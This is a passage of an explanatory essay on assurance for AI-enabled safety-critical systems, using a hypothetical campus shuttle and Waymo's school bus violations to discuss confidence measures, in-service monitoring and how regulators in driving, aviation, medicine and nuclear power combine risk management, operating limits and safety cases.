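Methods that average confidence across claims can hide a failing claim. If 19 claims have 95% confidence and one has 5%, the average is still 90.5%. The result can also depend on how the argument is divided. Two claims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. Splitting the stronger one into ten smaller claims with 95% each raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence.

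Bloomfield and Rushby reply that in Assurance 2.0 nobody calculates anything until reviewers have judged every claim true, and that reviewers would have rejected the incomplete hazard list and the claim with 5% confidence long before then. Bloomfield and Rushby also call the splitting example contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign deserves less confidence than the whole campaign.

This reply works for the extreme cases. It is less helpful for a claim with 70% confidence, because reviewers have to decide whether 70% counts as true and the method gives no threshold. The splitting problem also goes away only if the assessors remember to lower their estimates. Like the old calculations, the new one is supported by worked examples. Graydon and Holloway want controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone relies on such numbers to approve a critical system.

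Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute values. They use them to compare arguments and find weak parts, which seems the right use. If the shuttle's operators turn out to be the weakest part of the case, the university knows what to work on next, even if the figure for the whole case means little. Many practitioners would not use the numbers even for this. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and one had a positive view.

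### Doubts that nobody has thought of

Like risk registers, confidence calculations leave out problems nobody foresaw, such as the students on sledges. Nobody can put a probability on a defeater without first describing it.

The case's authors can add a side-claim that the hazard list is complete and assign it 99% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest supporting this with evidence that a diligent team used a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. But a diligent team that had missed the sledges could produce almost the same evidence. By Good's measure, evidence has little weight if it would look nearly the same whether the claim is true or false.

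A track record would be better. If three out of ten earlier campus shuttles had met a serious hazard that wasn't on their hazard lists, 30% would be a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that the eleventh will too. This estimate doesn't identify the hazard or how to prevent it. A new kind of system also has few earlier cases to count.

Experience in aviation suggests that these omissions matter more than easily quantified doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed to check that the system met its safety requirements. The failures came from requirements that didn't deal with all the hazards. In the Boeing 737 MAX, flight-control software could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, a hazard the developers had not dealt with.

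Barrett and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with cyberattacks. Developers can't test a model for attacks that nobody has invented, so the case relies on detecting new attacks after release. Detection might fail too, which leaves a residual doubt. To accept that doubt, developers have to assess its risk, which requires knowing about the attacks. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, so that the harm stays limited whatever the cause. For the shuttle, driving at 5 m/s instead of 8 m/s would cut the energy of any collision by about 60%, whether it hits a sledge or some other unexpected object.

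### Challengers and counter-cases

People can still turn some unknown doubts into known ones by looking for them. Barrett and colleagues propose three rounds of challenge. The case's writers first attack it themselves, for instance by imagining that it has failed and asking why. Colleagues who didn't help write it then challenge it, followed by outsiders such as independent researchers or government agencies. The writers repair the case after each round.

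Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, where the defence and the prosecution are biased in opposite directions. This partly answers Leveson's objection that authors look for whatever supports their claim. It seems to have worked at least once, when an outside review of a missile defence system found a risk of inadvertent launch. One participant gave part of the credit to reviewers who were not trying to confirm that the system was safe.

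A counter-case takes this further by having somebody argue the opposite claim. A second team at the university might have to argue that the shuttle will seriously injure somebody within a year. The team would have to describe a specific way for this to happen and find evidence for it, so it would have more reason than the authors to walk the route in November and notice the wet leaves. The authors then have to refute the counter-case or change the shuttle. Assurance 2.0 also allows authors to build a whole argument by refuting the claim that the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a successful use of such arguments for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN.

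*Assurance 2.0* (2020), an early account of the method, links confidence in a case to the number and severity of the defeaters that its authors have dealt with. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should raise the university's confidence or only restore it to its earlier level. The answer probably depends on whether the investigation could have confirmed the defeater. Refuting fifty trivial objections is therefore no reason for more confidence, but passing the repeated low-sun test is, because the detector could easily have failed it.

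A weak counter-case is also hard to interpret. The shuttle may be safe, or the challengers may have lacked time, imagination or access to the data. The university could check by hiding ten known flaws in their copy of the case. If they found only four, it would know not to rely on their failure to find other flaws. But somebody had to think of those ten flaws, so even a perfect score would show little about the flaws that nobody has imagined. Challengers also can't examine behaviour that doesn't exist yet, such as what students will do in front of the shuttle once they learn that it always stops.

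## Checking safety after release

By the shuttle's second term, the students have learned that it always stops, and many now step out without waiting. The safety case assumed 5,000 dangerous encounters per 10 million km. Suppose there are now 15,000, and the detector and the monitor still fail together in one encounter out of 10,000. The expected number of serious injuries rises from 0.5 to 1.5, which is above the target of one. The original reasoning contained no mistake, but its assumption about the number of dangerous encounters is no longer true.

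Burton and McDermid treat this as part of assurance uncertainty, because an argument can stop being valid as the system, its surroundings and society's view of tolerable risk evolve. Here are four ways the shuttle's case could fail:

| What changes | Example | Part of the case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | A hall of residence opens beside the loop, and its residents ride e-scooters | Staged encounters resemble real ones |
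| Software | An update makes the detector slower to report people in dark coats | The detector misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians at 20 m |
| People | After a mild winter, staff skip the morning inspection | Operators take the shuttle out of service in snow and ice |
| Accepted risk | After a death in another city, the university halves its limit | The definition of "acceptably safe" |

The last change can happen even if the shuttle and the road stay the same. Even with the original 5,000 encounters, collisions with pedestrians would use up the entire new limit.

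### From a claim to an indicator

Each safety performance indicator, the kind of measurement that UL 4600 requires, needs a threshold that shows when a claim may no longer hold. The developers could build one for the detector subclaim and use it like this, with invented figures:

1. **Choose the quantity.** They measure the share of pedestrians in plain view at 20 m whom the detector failed to report at that distance. The shuttles store their lidar data, so analysts can trace each person back to the moment when they were 20 m away.
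2. **Set a threshold.** The analysts check 2,000 randomly chosen pedestrians a week. They expect the detector to miss about 0.3% of them, or six people, and set the threshold at 12.
3. **Collect the data.** They record the software version, weather and light for each miss.
4. **Investigate a breach.** They look for what the misses have in common, such as low sun or last week's update.
5. **Restrict or withdraw the shuttle.** Until they know the cause, they limit it to 5 m/s. It then stops within 6 m on dry ground, so it no longer depends on detection at 20 m. If the detector also misses people at close range, they take the shuttle out of service.
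6. **Revise the argument.** They repair the shuttle or weaken the claim, and check every claim that relied on it.

A breach would undermine the claim that the detector misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians at 20 m. The main claim would then lack support until the team dealt with the problem, though the claim about the monitor would still stand.

The threshold of 12 is a compromise between avoiding false alarms and catching deterioration. If the detector's true miss rate is 0.3%, chance will cause a false alarm in about one week out of 50. If the rate has risen to 1%, the team will notice in 49 weeks out of 50. A threshold of 20, which is exactly 1% of the sample, would catch that rise in only about half the weeks.

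This indicator's sample leaves out any pedestrian whom both the camera and the lidar miss. The university therefore needs some evidence that doesn't come from the shuttle, such as footage from fixed cameras at the stops or complaints from pedestrians.

### Fast and slow feedback

The detector indicator can reveal a problem within a week. If the university counted serious injuries instead, a fleet that exactly met its target would have one every 20 years, and the count would stay at zero until somebody was hurt. Operators therefore have to watch for minor events that tend to come before serious ones, such as missed detections, near misses and hard braking.

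Minor events are a useful warning only while their link to serious harm stays the same. If the developers make the monitor less sensitive to avoid needless stops, hard braking might fall by half. That would look like an improvement even though the shuttle had become more dangerous. The university would need to count late interventions as well.

Some severe harms happen without minor incidents beforehand that the university could count. A bad map update could send all twenty shuttles onto a footpath on the same morning, after months of perfect scores on every indicator. For hazards like this, the university has to rely on checking the update beforehand and installing it in one shuttle first.

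### Safety cases that update themselves

Revising a safety argument by hand can take weeks, which is too slow for monthly updates. Some researchers therefore want dynamic assurance cases, which software keeps current as new evidence arrives. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes one way to build them. Each claim about a component becomes a machine-readable record with six fields: the property, a plain-language description, the metric, the measured value, the evidence and the context in which the result holds. The evidence field includes a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the exact component the developers tested. A retrained component has a different hash, so the old results don't automatically apply to it.

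Rules then combine the records. In one of Zhao's examples, a system that answers questions from documents counts as "truthful" only if its data have passed an accuracy check and its search step finds the relevant documents often enough. Before each release, a program checks the records against a safety policy and blocks the release if any record falls short. Zhao built a prototype that did this for a system of this kind.

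Zhao's evidence comes from the development pipeline, so the case changes only when developers build something, even if students change their habits. The university could add the weekly miss rate to the scheme as another record. The scheme would then mark the detector claim as unsupported on the same day as a breach, and could lower the speed limit automatically.

The rules for combining records need as much scrutiny as the records. Zhao suggests that a conservative score for two models that vote together might be the lower of their individual scores, which is 0.6 for models scoring 0.8 and 0.6. That score is too high if the pair succeeds only when both models are right and they fail on different inputs. The first then fails on 20% of inputs and the second on another 40%, so the pair succeeds on only 40%. A program applying this rule would repeat the mistake at every update without anyone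 checking it.

The software also updates only the claims that somebody has written. It could report that the detector has got worse, but it couldn't add a claim about e-scooters.

### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses but drove on while these signals were still active.

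Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature for moving out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off. The older feature had not changed, so in a scheme like Zhao's its fingerprint would still have matched its old test results. To find the fault, Waymo would have needed to test the whole car around stopped school buses, in traffic that triggered the wrong prediction.

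On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus, then drove around the front of it and down its left side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report about this one incident. The agency reasoned in its *ODI Resume* (2025) that similar incidents had probably happened already, since the cars were driving about two million miles a week.

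By then Waymo's engineers were analysing a rise in such events and had found the cause or were about to. On 30 October the company decided to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule, and it installed the fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. At this stage the feedback loop worked fairly well, and no car had hit anyone.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had learned of the problem from its bus cameras. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, none of its bus drivers had reported anything, but the Atlanta incident prompted the district to review the video. It found 19 violations up to 14 November. In one, a car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

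On 20 November the district complained that five of the violations had happened after Waymo announced on 5 November that the update was in place. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 and from 15:00 to 19:00. But all five violations happened before Waymo finished the rollout on 17 November, so the cars involved may still have had the old software. The district told Reuters about a further violation on 1 December, in a story on the AI Incident Database. Because that violation came after the rollout, it was much stronger evidence that the update had not fixed the problem.

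Waymo refused to stop driving at those times. On 5 December it announced a software recall, though all 3,067 affected vehicles already had the update. The company believed its changes had made the cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Early that month, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses for four hours of tests with two cars. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations in total.

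One of the later violations had a different immediate cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The board, which investigates accidents but can't order recalls, has not yet determined the probable cause. It later added a violation of 25 March to its investigation.

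On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had solved their school bus safety problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was fully in place. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026)). The agency has not concluded that the fix failed.

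### Why nobody can say whether the fix worked

Waymo's fix supports the narrow claim that the cars no longer drive off because their software judges that they are blocking the bus. Parents care about the broader claim that the cars stay stopped for school buses. The violation of 12 January counts against only the broader claim, because the car stopped, requested help and received the wrong answer. A count of violations doesn't show which claim each one counts against, so someone has to establish the cause of each violation. The shuttle is also vulnerable to wrong instructions, because its remote operator decides when to release the brakes after a contact.

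The public figures from Austin are also too small to show whether the fix worked. The district found 19 violations in about 12 weeks, or roughly 1.5 a week. From the end of the rollout to mid-January, it found five more. If the holidays left about six weeks of school in that period, about nine would have been expected at the old rate. Even if nothing had improved, there would be a 12% chance of five or fewer. The figures are consistent with a fix that prevented half of the violations or none of them.

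NHTSA found that most incidents came after the fix, but this doesn't show that the fix failed to reduce the incident rate, because the faulty release was on the road for only about three months. If there were 10 incidents in those three months and 20 in the following nine, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by a third. If the fleet was also growing, the rate per car would have fallen by more than that.

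To compare rates properly, investigators need to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked for this number for each vehicle in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Without it, outsiders also can't settle whether the cars do better or worse than human drivers. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimated that Waymo's record at school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of humans, while Waymo believes its updated cars do better.

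The absence of citations since March is encouraging but hard to interpret. The period includes the summer holidays, and a violation can lead to a citation only if someone records it. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, but Koopman points out that reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to see a violation. A city without bus cameras could therefore have many violations and few citations.

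Waymo's overall crash record doesn't help to show how well its cars handle stopped school buses. These encounters make up a tiny part of all driving, so the cars could get much worse at them without visibly changing the overall figures. Koopman adds that if the behaviour was new in autumn 2025, the earlier miles were driven with different software and clearly did not predict it.

Engineers could get the quickest evidence for the narrow claim by replaying the recorded encounters through both versions of the software. If the old version drives off and the new one remains stopped, the fix works in those encounters. For the broader claim, they would need a log of every encounter with a stopped bus, sorted by software version, and ideally an outsider to check the log against video from the buses.

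Collecting that evidence takes months, and meanwhile the company has to decide whether to keep its cars on the road. Waymo did restrict its cars because of the floods and the closed freeway lanes. The limit Austin wanted would have been easy to enforce because it depended only on the time. But it would have suspended the service for more than eight hours each school day, and if passengers had switched to human drivers, it might have caused more injuries than it prevented.

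Koopman mentions two less drastic options: putting safety drivers in the cars, or routing the cars away from the bus positions that tracking apps publish. Routing around the buses seems the better first step, because it would cost little and would not depend on the software that had just failed. Koopman also wants state regulators to consider a points system like the one for human drivers, so that repeated dangerous violations would force a company to stop or accept narrower operating limits. California's freeway ban had a similar effect without a points system.

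The university can decide some of this before its shuttle carries anyone. If the detector indicator reaches its threshold, the 5 m/s speed limit applies from the next trip. The team can lift the limit only after it has found the cause, reproduced the misses with the old software, shown that they disappear with the new software in the same conditions, and recorded four weeks below the threshold. Four weeks is arbitrary, but agreeing on a number will be easier now than when passengers are complaining about a slow shuttle.

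## How regulators combine the three tools in driving, aviation, medicine and nuclear power

In Europe, the university would need a public authority to approve the shuttle before extending its route across a public road to the railway station. The authorities responsible for cars, aircraft, medical software and nuclear plants all use some mixture of risk management, operating limits and safety arguments, but the mixture varies a lot.

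### The UN driving rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum of vehicle regulators voted for the first global rules on automated driving systems. The rules come in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone sells it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

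Neither version binds manufacturers yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object to Regulation 185. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

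Each country decides whether to put the global version into its own law. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the January draft, predicts that the United States will almost certainly not do so. The American regulator NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks these negotiations. China published a mandatory standard on 30 July 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs reports will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

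A separate guidance document explains how to meet the UN requirements and adds no new ones. The forum received a draft in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026)).

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026)). An authority deciding whether to approve the shuttle therefore mostly has to judge an argument that it is safe.

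The EU has had a similar law since 2022 that explicitly covers shuttles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to vehicles that carry passengers "on a predefined area" or along a fixed route. Its original text, which the Commission has since amended, defines several terms that help in following the shuttle through an approval.

### The audit of the manufacturer

The authority first needs evidence about the manufacturer. The UN rules in effect make a risk management framework compulsory by requiring the manufacturer to run a safety management system. The system must cover development, production, deployment and the period afterwards, with regular independent audits, both internal and external.

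Auditors can check that the crouching-student hazard in row 17 of the risk register has an owner, a treatment and a review date. They can also ask how the team looked for hazards and whether it investigates near misses. The answers matter because the safety case depends on the list of hazards being reasonably complete but can't establish this by itself.

The audit covers only a sample, though. Suppose the manufacturer has 400 hazards on file and handled ten of them badly. If the auditors pick 20 at random, there is a 60% chance that they see none of the ten. Auditors who choose the most dangerous entries will do better.

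### Operating limits and what happens after a stop

The manufacturer next describes the operational design domain (ODD), including the area, road types, speed limits, weather, light and other traffic. The authority uses this description to see which conditions the safety case has to cover and which ones the tests should sample. The manufacturer also has to show in the safety case that the shuttle detects when it is leaving those conditions.

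When the shuttle can't continue, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, which the UN text calls a "mitigated risk condition". In September 2026, three months after the vote, Britain submitted a paper with open questions about how to define the condition, how to assess its risk and what the manufacturer must do afterwards (GlobalAutoRegs).

The pedestrian under the Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco was injured partly because the car moved again after it had stopped. The international standard ISO 23793-1 now requires human involvement before a vehicle resumes operation from a minimal risk condition (*Automated vehicles*, 2026). Under the EU regulation, an on-board or remote operator may request that a stopped vehicle move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. The robotaxi reached about twice that speed. The cap would make such an accident less severe, but a person under the vehicle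 could still be badly hurt, so the operator's view of the scene is the more important safeguard.

The regulation lets the remote operator do this only "provided it is safe to do so", so somebody has to decide what cameras, training and procedure that requires. Remote staff can make mistakes, as when an assistant wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals. Britain has also proposed that regulators consider how a vehicle must perform when expected remote help doesn't arrive. For the shuttle, the safest response is probably to stay where it is with the brakes on, even if that blocks the road to the station.

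### The safety case

The central document is a safety case, whose main claim is that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk. *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* (Gardner, 2026) describes the required level of safety as at least that of a competent and careful human driver.

The rules give no accident rate for this driver. The EU's 2022 definition is looser still, because it compares the risk with that of "a manually driven vehicle in comparable transportation services" without mentioning the driver's competence. The choice of comparison could decide whether the shuttle passes. The manufacturer has to propose a figure, such as one serious injury per 10 million km, and the authority judges both the figure and the argument that the shuttle meets it.

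One requirement in the January draft looks much stricter. Sidley quotes it as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Taken literally, this rules out the shuttle, whose safety case accepts 0.5 collisions per 10 million km, and every other vehicle with any chance of causing a collision. An authority can sensibly apply the requirement only together with the test of unreasonable risk.

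The definitions can help developers find hazards. The EU regulation divides driving situations into nominal, critical and failure scenarios, and its examples of critical ones include "low sunlight glaring cameras". A team that worked through the text would have tested the shuttle in low sun even if no cyclist had suggested it. The regulation also mentions the condition of the road surface, which might have led someone to think of wet leaves.

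Even a basic definition can remain unsettled. In May 2026 an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users". Others asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects. The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, so the experts postponed the question. Regulators face the same difficulty here that arises in specifying "pedestrian".

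### The tests

The manufacturer has to combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and show that its simulator is credible. The authority can ask for demonstrations and further tests.

If the authority stages 60 encounters on a track and the shuttle stops in time in all of them, the rule of three supports a failure rate below 5%. The failure rate claimed in the safety case is 0.01%, and 60 tests are far too few to confirm it. They would usually expose a shuttle that fails in 1 encounter out of 10, but a shuttle that fails in 1 out of 100 would pass all 60 more than half the time.

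The authority can get more out of the same tests by using them to check the simulator. Before each run, the manufacturer uses the simulator to predict where the shuttle will stop. If the prediction is 8 m from the dummy and the shuttle stops 3 m away, the authority has reason to doubt thousands of simulated runs. The authority should choose situations where the simulator is most likely to be wrong, such as a wet road in low sun, instead of the fair-weather encounters the manufacturer would like to show.

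The Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026) reports that China's standard adds uniform test scenarios to the UN's combination of methods. Uniform tests help regulators compare vehicles and make it harder for manufacturers to get a weak one approved by argument. But manufacturers can also train for the tests, so good results would be weaker evidence of how a vehicle would perform in other situations.

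Another British paper from September found that some requirements in the UN text have no matching provision for authorities to assess them, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. The first kind of gap is worse for safety, because a manufacturer could fail to meet a requirement without any set procedure to reveal it.

### What the authority has to believe

The EU application form has an entry for a "Manufacturer Statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks". The authority doesn't have to accept the statement without support, but much of the support also comes from the manufacturer. For the shuttle, the division might look like this:

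| Part of the approval | What the authority can check | What it mostly has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Management system | Procedures, interviews, a sample of records | Staff follow the procedures when no auditor is there |
| Operating limits | Whether the shuttle stops when staged rain reaches the limit | The list of relevant conditions is complete |
| Safety case | Whether the evidence supports the claims | The developers left out no unfavourable results |
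| Simulation | A few dozen runs repeated on a track | The other runs are just as accurate |
| Reports in service | Police records and complaints | The company counts near misses that nobody else saw |

The problem gets harder if the manufacturer buys the driving system from a supplier. Britain has examined whether authorities could approve such systems separately, as they do with tyres and lights, so that one audit could serve many vehicle models. But the British paper warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could be unclear. For the shuttle, the supplier might know how the detector fails and the vehicle maker how the lidar monitor fails, but neither would know enough to show that the two fail independently.

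End-to-end systems, which use a single AI model for the whole task from camera images to driving decisions, also leave less to inspect. In October 2026 Japan asked its fellow regulators to consider whether these systems need their own requirements, because outsiders can see little of how the model decides and may struggle to reproduce a failure or find its cause. An authority can still test such a vehicle from outside, but it can't check a claim about the pedestrian detector if the system doesn't have a separate one.

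Under the 1958 agreement behind Regulation 185, countries recognise each other's approvals, so they have to trust the authority that grants them. Switzerland asked whether the rule on an authority's competence also applies to authorities that only accept another's approval. Britain's representative answered that it applies only to those that grant one (GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026)). Mutual recognition saves a great deal of duplicated work, but it also means that one authority's mistake about a safety case can affect every country that accepts its approval.

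The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, raised a related objection to a draft EU act. It says an audit is not enough to show that a vehicle obeys another country's traffic rules, and wants authorities to check this in real driving in that country. That seems right, and the check is cheap compared with the rest of an approval.

### Reporting in service

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to revise its hazard analysis.

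Vehicles also have to record data about safety-relevant events. A May 2026 amendment to the global version requires images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). These images should show most collisions well but may not explain all of them. If a student crouched in front of the waiting shuttle ten seconds before it pulled away, the student would already be out of the camera's view in the first image, and investigators would have to work out how the student got there.

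Regulators are still deciding which measurements to watch. The European Commission tested some candidates on American recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best one, based on the distance to the road user ahead, rated a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time (an "area under the curve" of 0.883).

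Even with that accuracy, most flags would be false alarms because crashes are rare. Suppose the threshold catches 80% of crashes and also flags 20% of normal stretches of driving. If one stretch in 1,000 ends in a crash, there are about 250 flags for every crash caught. A manufacturer couldn't investigate them all, though a sudden rise in flags after an update would still be a useful warning. The data also come from human drivers, who brake late and follow too closely for reasons that may not apply to software.

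Updates are a harder problem. EU law gives approved software an identification number so that an authority can tell which version it assessed, but frequent new versions of a learned model would mean a lot of reassessment. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a system of audited processes covering data, training, testing and changes, partly to avoid approving model updates again. Audited processes would help, but Waymo had engineers, tests and a release process when its August 2025 update made cars drive past school buses. An authority that gives up reassessment would need to see the results of whole-vehicle tests, not only proof that the company has a procedure for them.

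### Aviation: assuring the learning and guarding the result

Testing can't demonstrate failure rates as low as aviation regulators require, so for conventional software they rely heavily on how developers write and check the code. That approach needs changes when developers train the software instead of writing it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its answer learning assurance. The aim is to find and correct errors in the learning process, and to show that the trained model also works on data it has not seen. For a network that finds the runway in camera images, the developers would:

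1. define the network's own operating conditions, such as daylight and a distance of 300 m to 3 km from the runway;
2. show that the training and test images cover these conditions;
3. train the network and test it on images they have kept apart;
4. convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, which may store its numbers less precisely;
5. test the converted network, because the conversion may have changed its answers;
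6. check the complete system against the original requirements.

Engineers often draw development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA draws a W because developers verify the model after training and again after conversion. The second check is easy to overlook, but conversion can make a model fail more often. If the original network finds the runway in 9,990 of 10,000 images and the converted one in 9,960, the converted network fails four times as often, although both are more than 99.5% accurate.

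The activities EASA expects resemble those in AMLAS, the York guidance. The main difference is that following AMLAS produces an argument, while EASA sets objectives for the applicant to meet. These objectives become more demanding as the AI's authority and the possible harm increase. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, but not more autonomous systems. It requires developers to finish training the AI before approval. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI.

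A joint committee of SAE and the European standards body EUROCAE is writing the corresponding industry standard, ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. It is supposed to give manufacturers an agreed process for machine learning, as existing standards do for ordinary aircraft software. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a paper from November, still lists it as in development. Until it appears, an applicant has to work out much of the evidence with the authority case by case, and may learn late in the project that some of it isn't good enough.

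Developers can also limit what the learned component does in flight. ASTM F3269, first published in 2017 and substantially revised in 2021, describes how to do this with runtime assurance, the aviation version of the Simplex architecture.

The F-16 fighter has a system of this kind that protects a human pilot. It continually predicts whether the aircraft could still avoid the ground by rolling upright and pulling up hard. If the pilot has lost consciousness or hasn't noticed the ground, the system performs this manoeuvre at the last moment. The US Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots. The system's designers put doing no harm first, not getting in the pilot's way second and avoiding collisions third. Pilots would probably have switched off a system that pulled up whenever they flew low on purpose.

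This monitor has an advantage over the shuttle's because mountains don't move. It can compare the aircraft's position with a stored map, so it needs no learned perception. A monitor for pedestrians, or for small drones near a runway, has to detect moving objects. ASTM F3269 gives developers a sound structure for such a monitor, but they still lack the sensor it needs.

Grosvenor and colleagues, who are presenting their own company's product, overstate the case when they say that nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance "now requires this pattern" of checking learned components from outside. Later in the paper they describe the sources as concept papers, roadmaps, a proposed rule and an unfinished standard, among others, and not as one certification regime. The guidance does seem to be moving toward such checks. The first AI in the American airspace management system, which the Federal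 Aviation Administration introduced in September 2026, follows a cautious version of the same idea, since controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

### Medicine: approving changes in advance

Medical software often improves when developers retrain it with data from more hospitals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to have to either review every significant update or let companies change approved devices unchecked. A December 2022 law added a third option, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

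The plan, which the company submits with the device, describes the intended changes, how they will be made and tested, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the method and the results meet the criteria. The device must keep its intended use, so software that finds strokes in brain scans could, for example, learn to handle another make of scanner but couldn't start diagnosing tumours.

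The testing method needs careful reading because repeated attempts can let a bad version pass by luck. Suppose the plan requires each new version to pass a statistical test on 300 stored scans, and an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing. If the company trains 20 inadequate versions and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Real versions would resemble each other, so the figure would differ, but the problem would remain. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh scans, and the company should report the failures as well.

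Such a plan works well for changes the company can describe beforehand, but it would have helped less with an unexpected interaction like the one behind Waymo's school bus violations. Although the company has to assess how its planned changes affect the rest of the device, it can test for a particular interaction only if someone already suspects it.

England has two safety standards for health software, whether or not it contains AI. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to write a clinical safety case, and DCB0160 requires the same of the hospital or other organisation that uses the software. Both standards also require a hazard log and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. NHS England was reviewing both standards in 2025.

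The two cases matter because each organisation knows something the other doesn't. For example, the manufacturer of software that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes might find that it leaves out an allergy in one of every 500 consultations that mention one. If the manufacturer assumes that doctors catch 90% of these omissions, it expects an uncorrected omission in one of every 5,000 such consultations. The hospital might watch its own clinics and find that tired doctors catch only half, which makes the rate one in 1,000, five times the manufacturer's estimate.

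This would suit general-purpose products, where the developer doesn't know what customers will do. One weakness is that the clinical safety officer who approves the case usually works for, or under contract to, the organisation that wants to sell or use the software, and no regulator routinely approves the case beforehand under these standards. Software that counts as a medical device must also meet separate rules. The guidance offers a five-by-five risk matrix, so the ranking errors Cox described can occur here too.

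### Nuclear power: limiting what the AI can do

British nuclear operators have long used all three tools together. Under its site licence, an operator must produce safety cases, run the plant within the limits those cases identify, and control any modification according to how much it could affect safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) examines the operator's reasoning and can refuse permission. A retrained network that could affect safety would count as a modification.

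ONR paid for a study of how AI could fit into this system. The resulting report, Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), advises assessors to start with the whole system, including the human operators, before analysing the AI component. It says that monitors must limit AI systems "to ensure they are both effective and safe". This is a consultancy's advice and not yet a formal ONR requirement, though it fits the established practice of protecting a reactor with equipment separate from its normal controls.

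A monitor limits the harm from each mistake, but the number of mistakes still matters. Suppose an AI controller pushes a plant towards a safety limit once a year, and the separate protection system fails to respond once in 10,000 times. An accident is then likely about once in 10,000 years. If a new version of the controller pushes the plant towards the limit once a week, an accident is likely about once in 190 years, even though the protection system hasn't changed. The operator therefore can't treat the AI as irrelevant to safety just because it has a good monitor.

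People may also have to act as monitors. Adelard expects human operators to recognise the symptoms of a misbehaving AI and counteract them. This is hard for someone who has watched the AI perform well for three years, so the safety case would need evidence that operators notice the symptoms, for instance from exercises with deliberately faulty advice.

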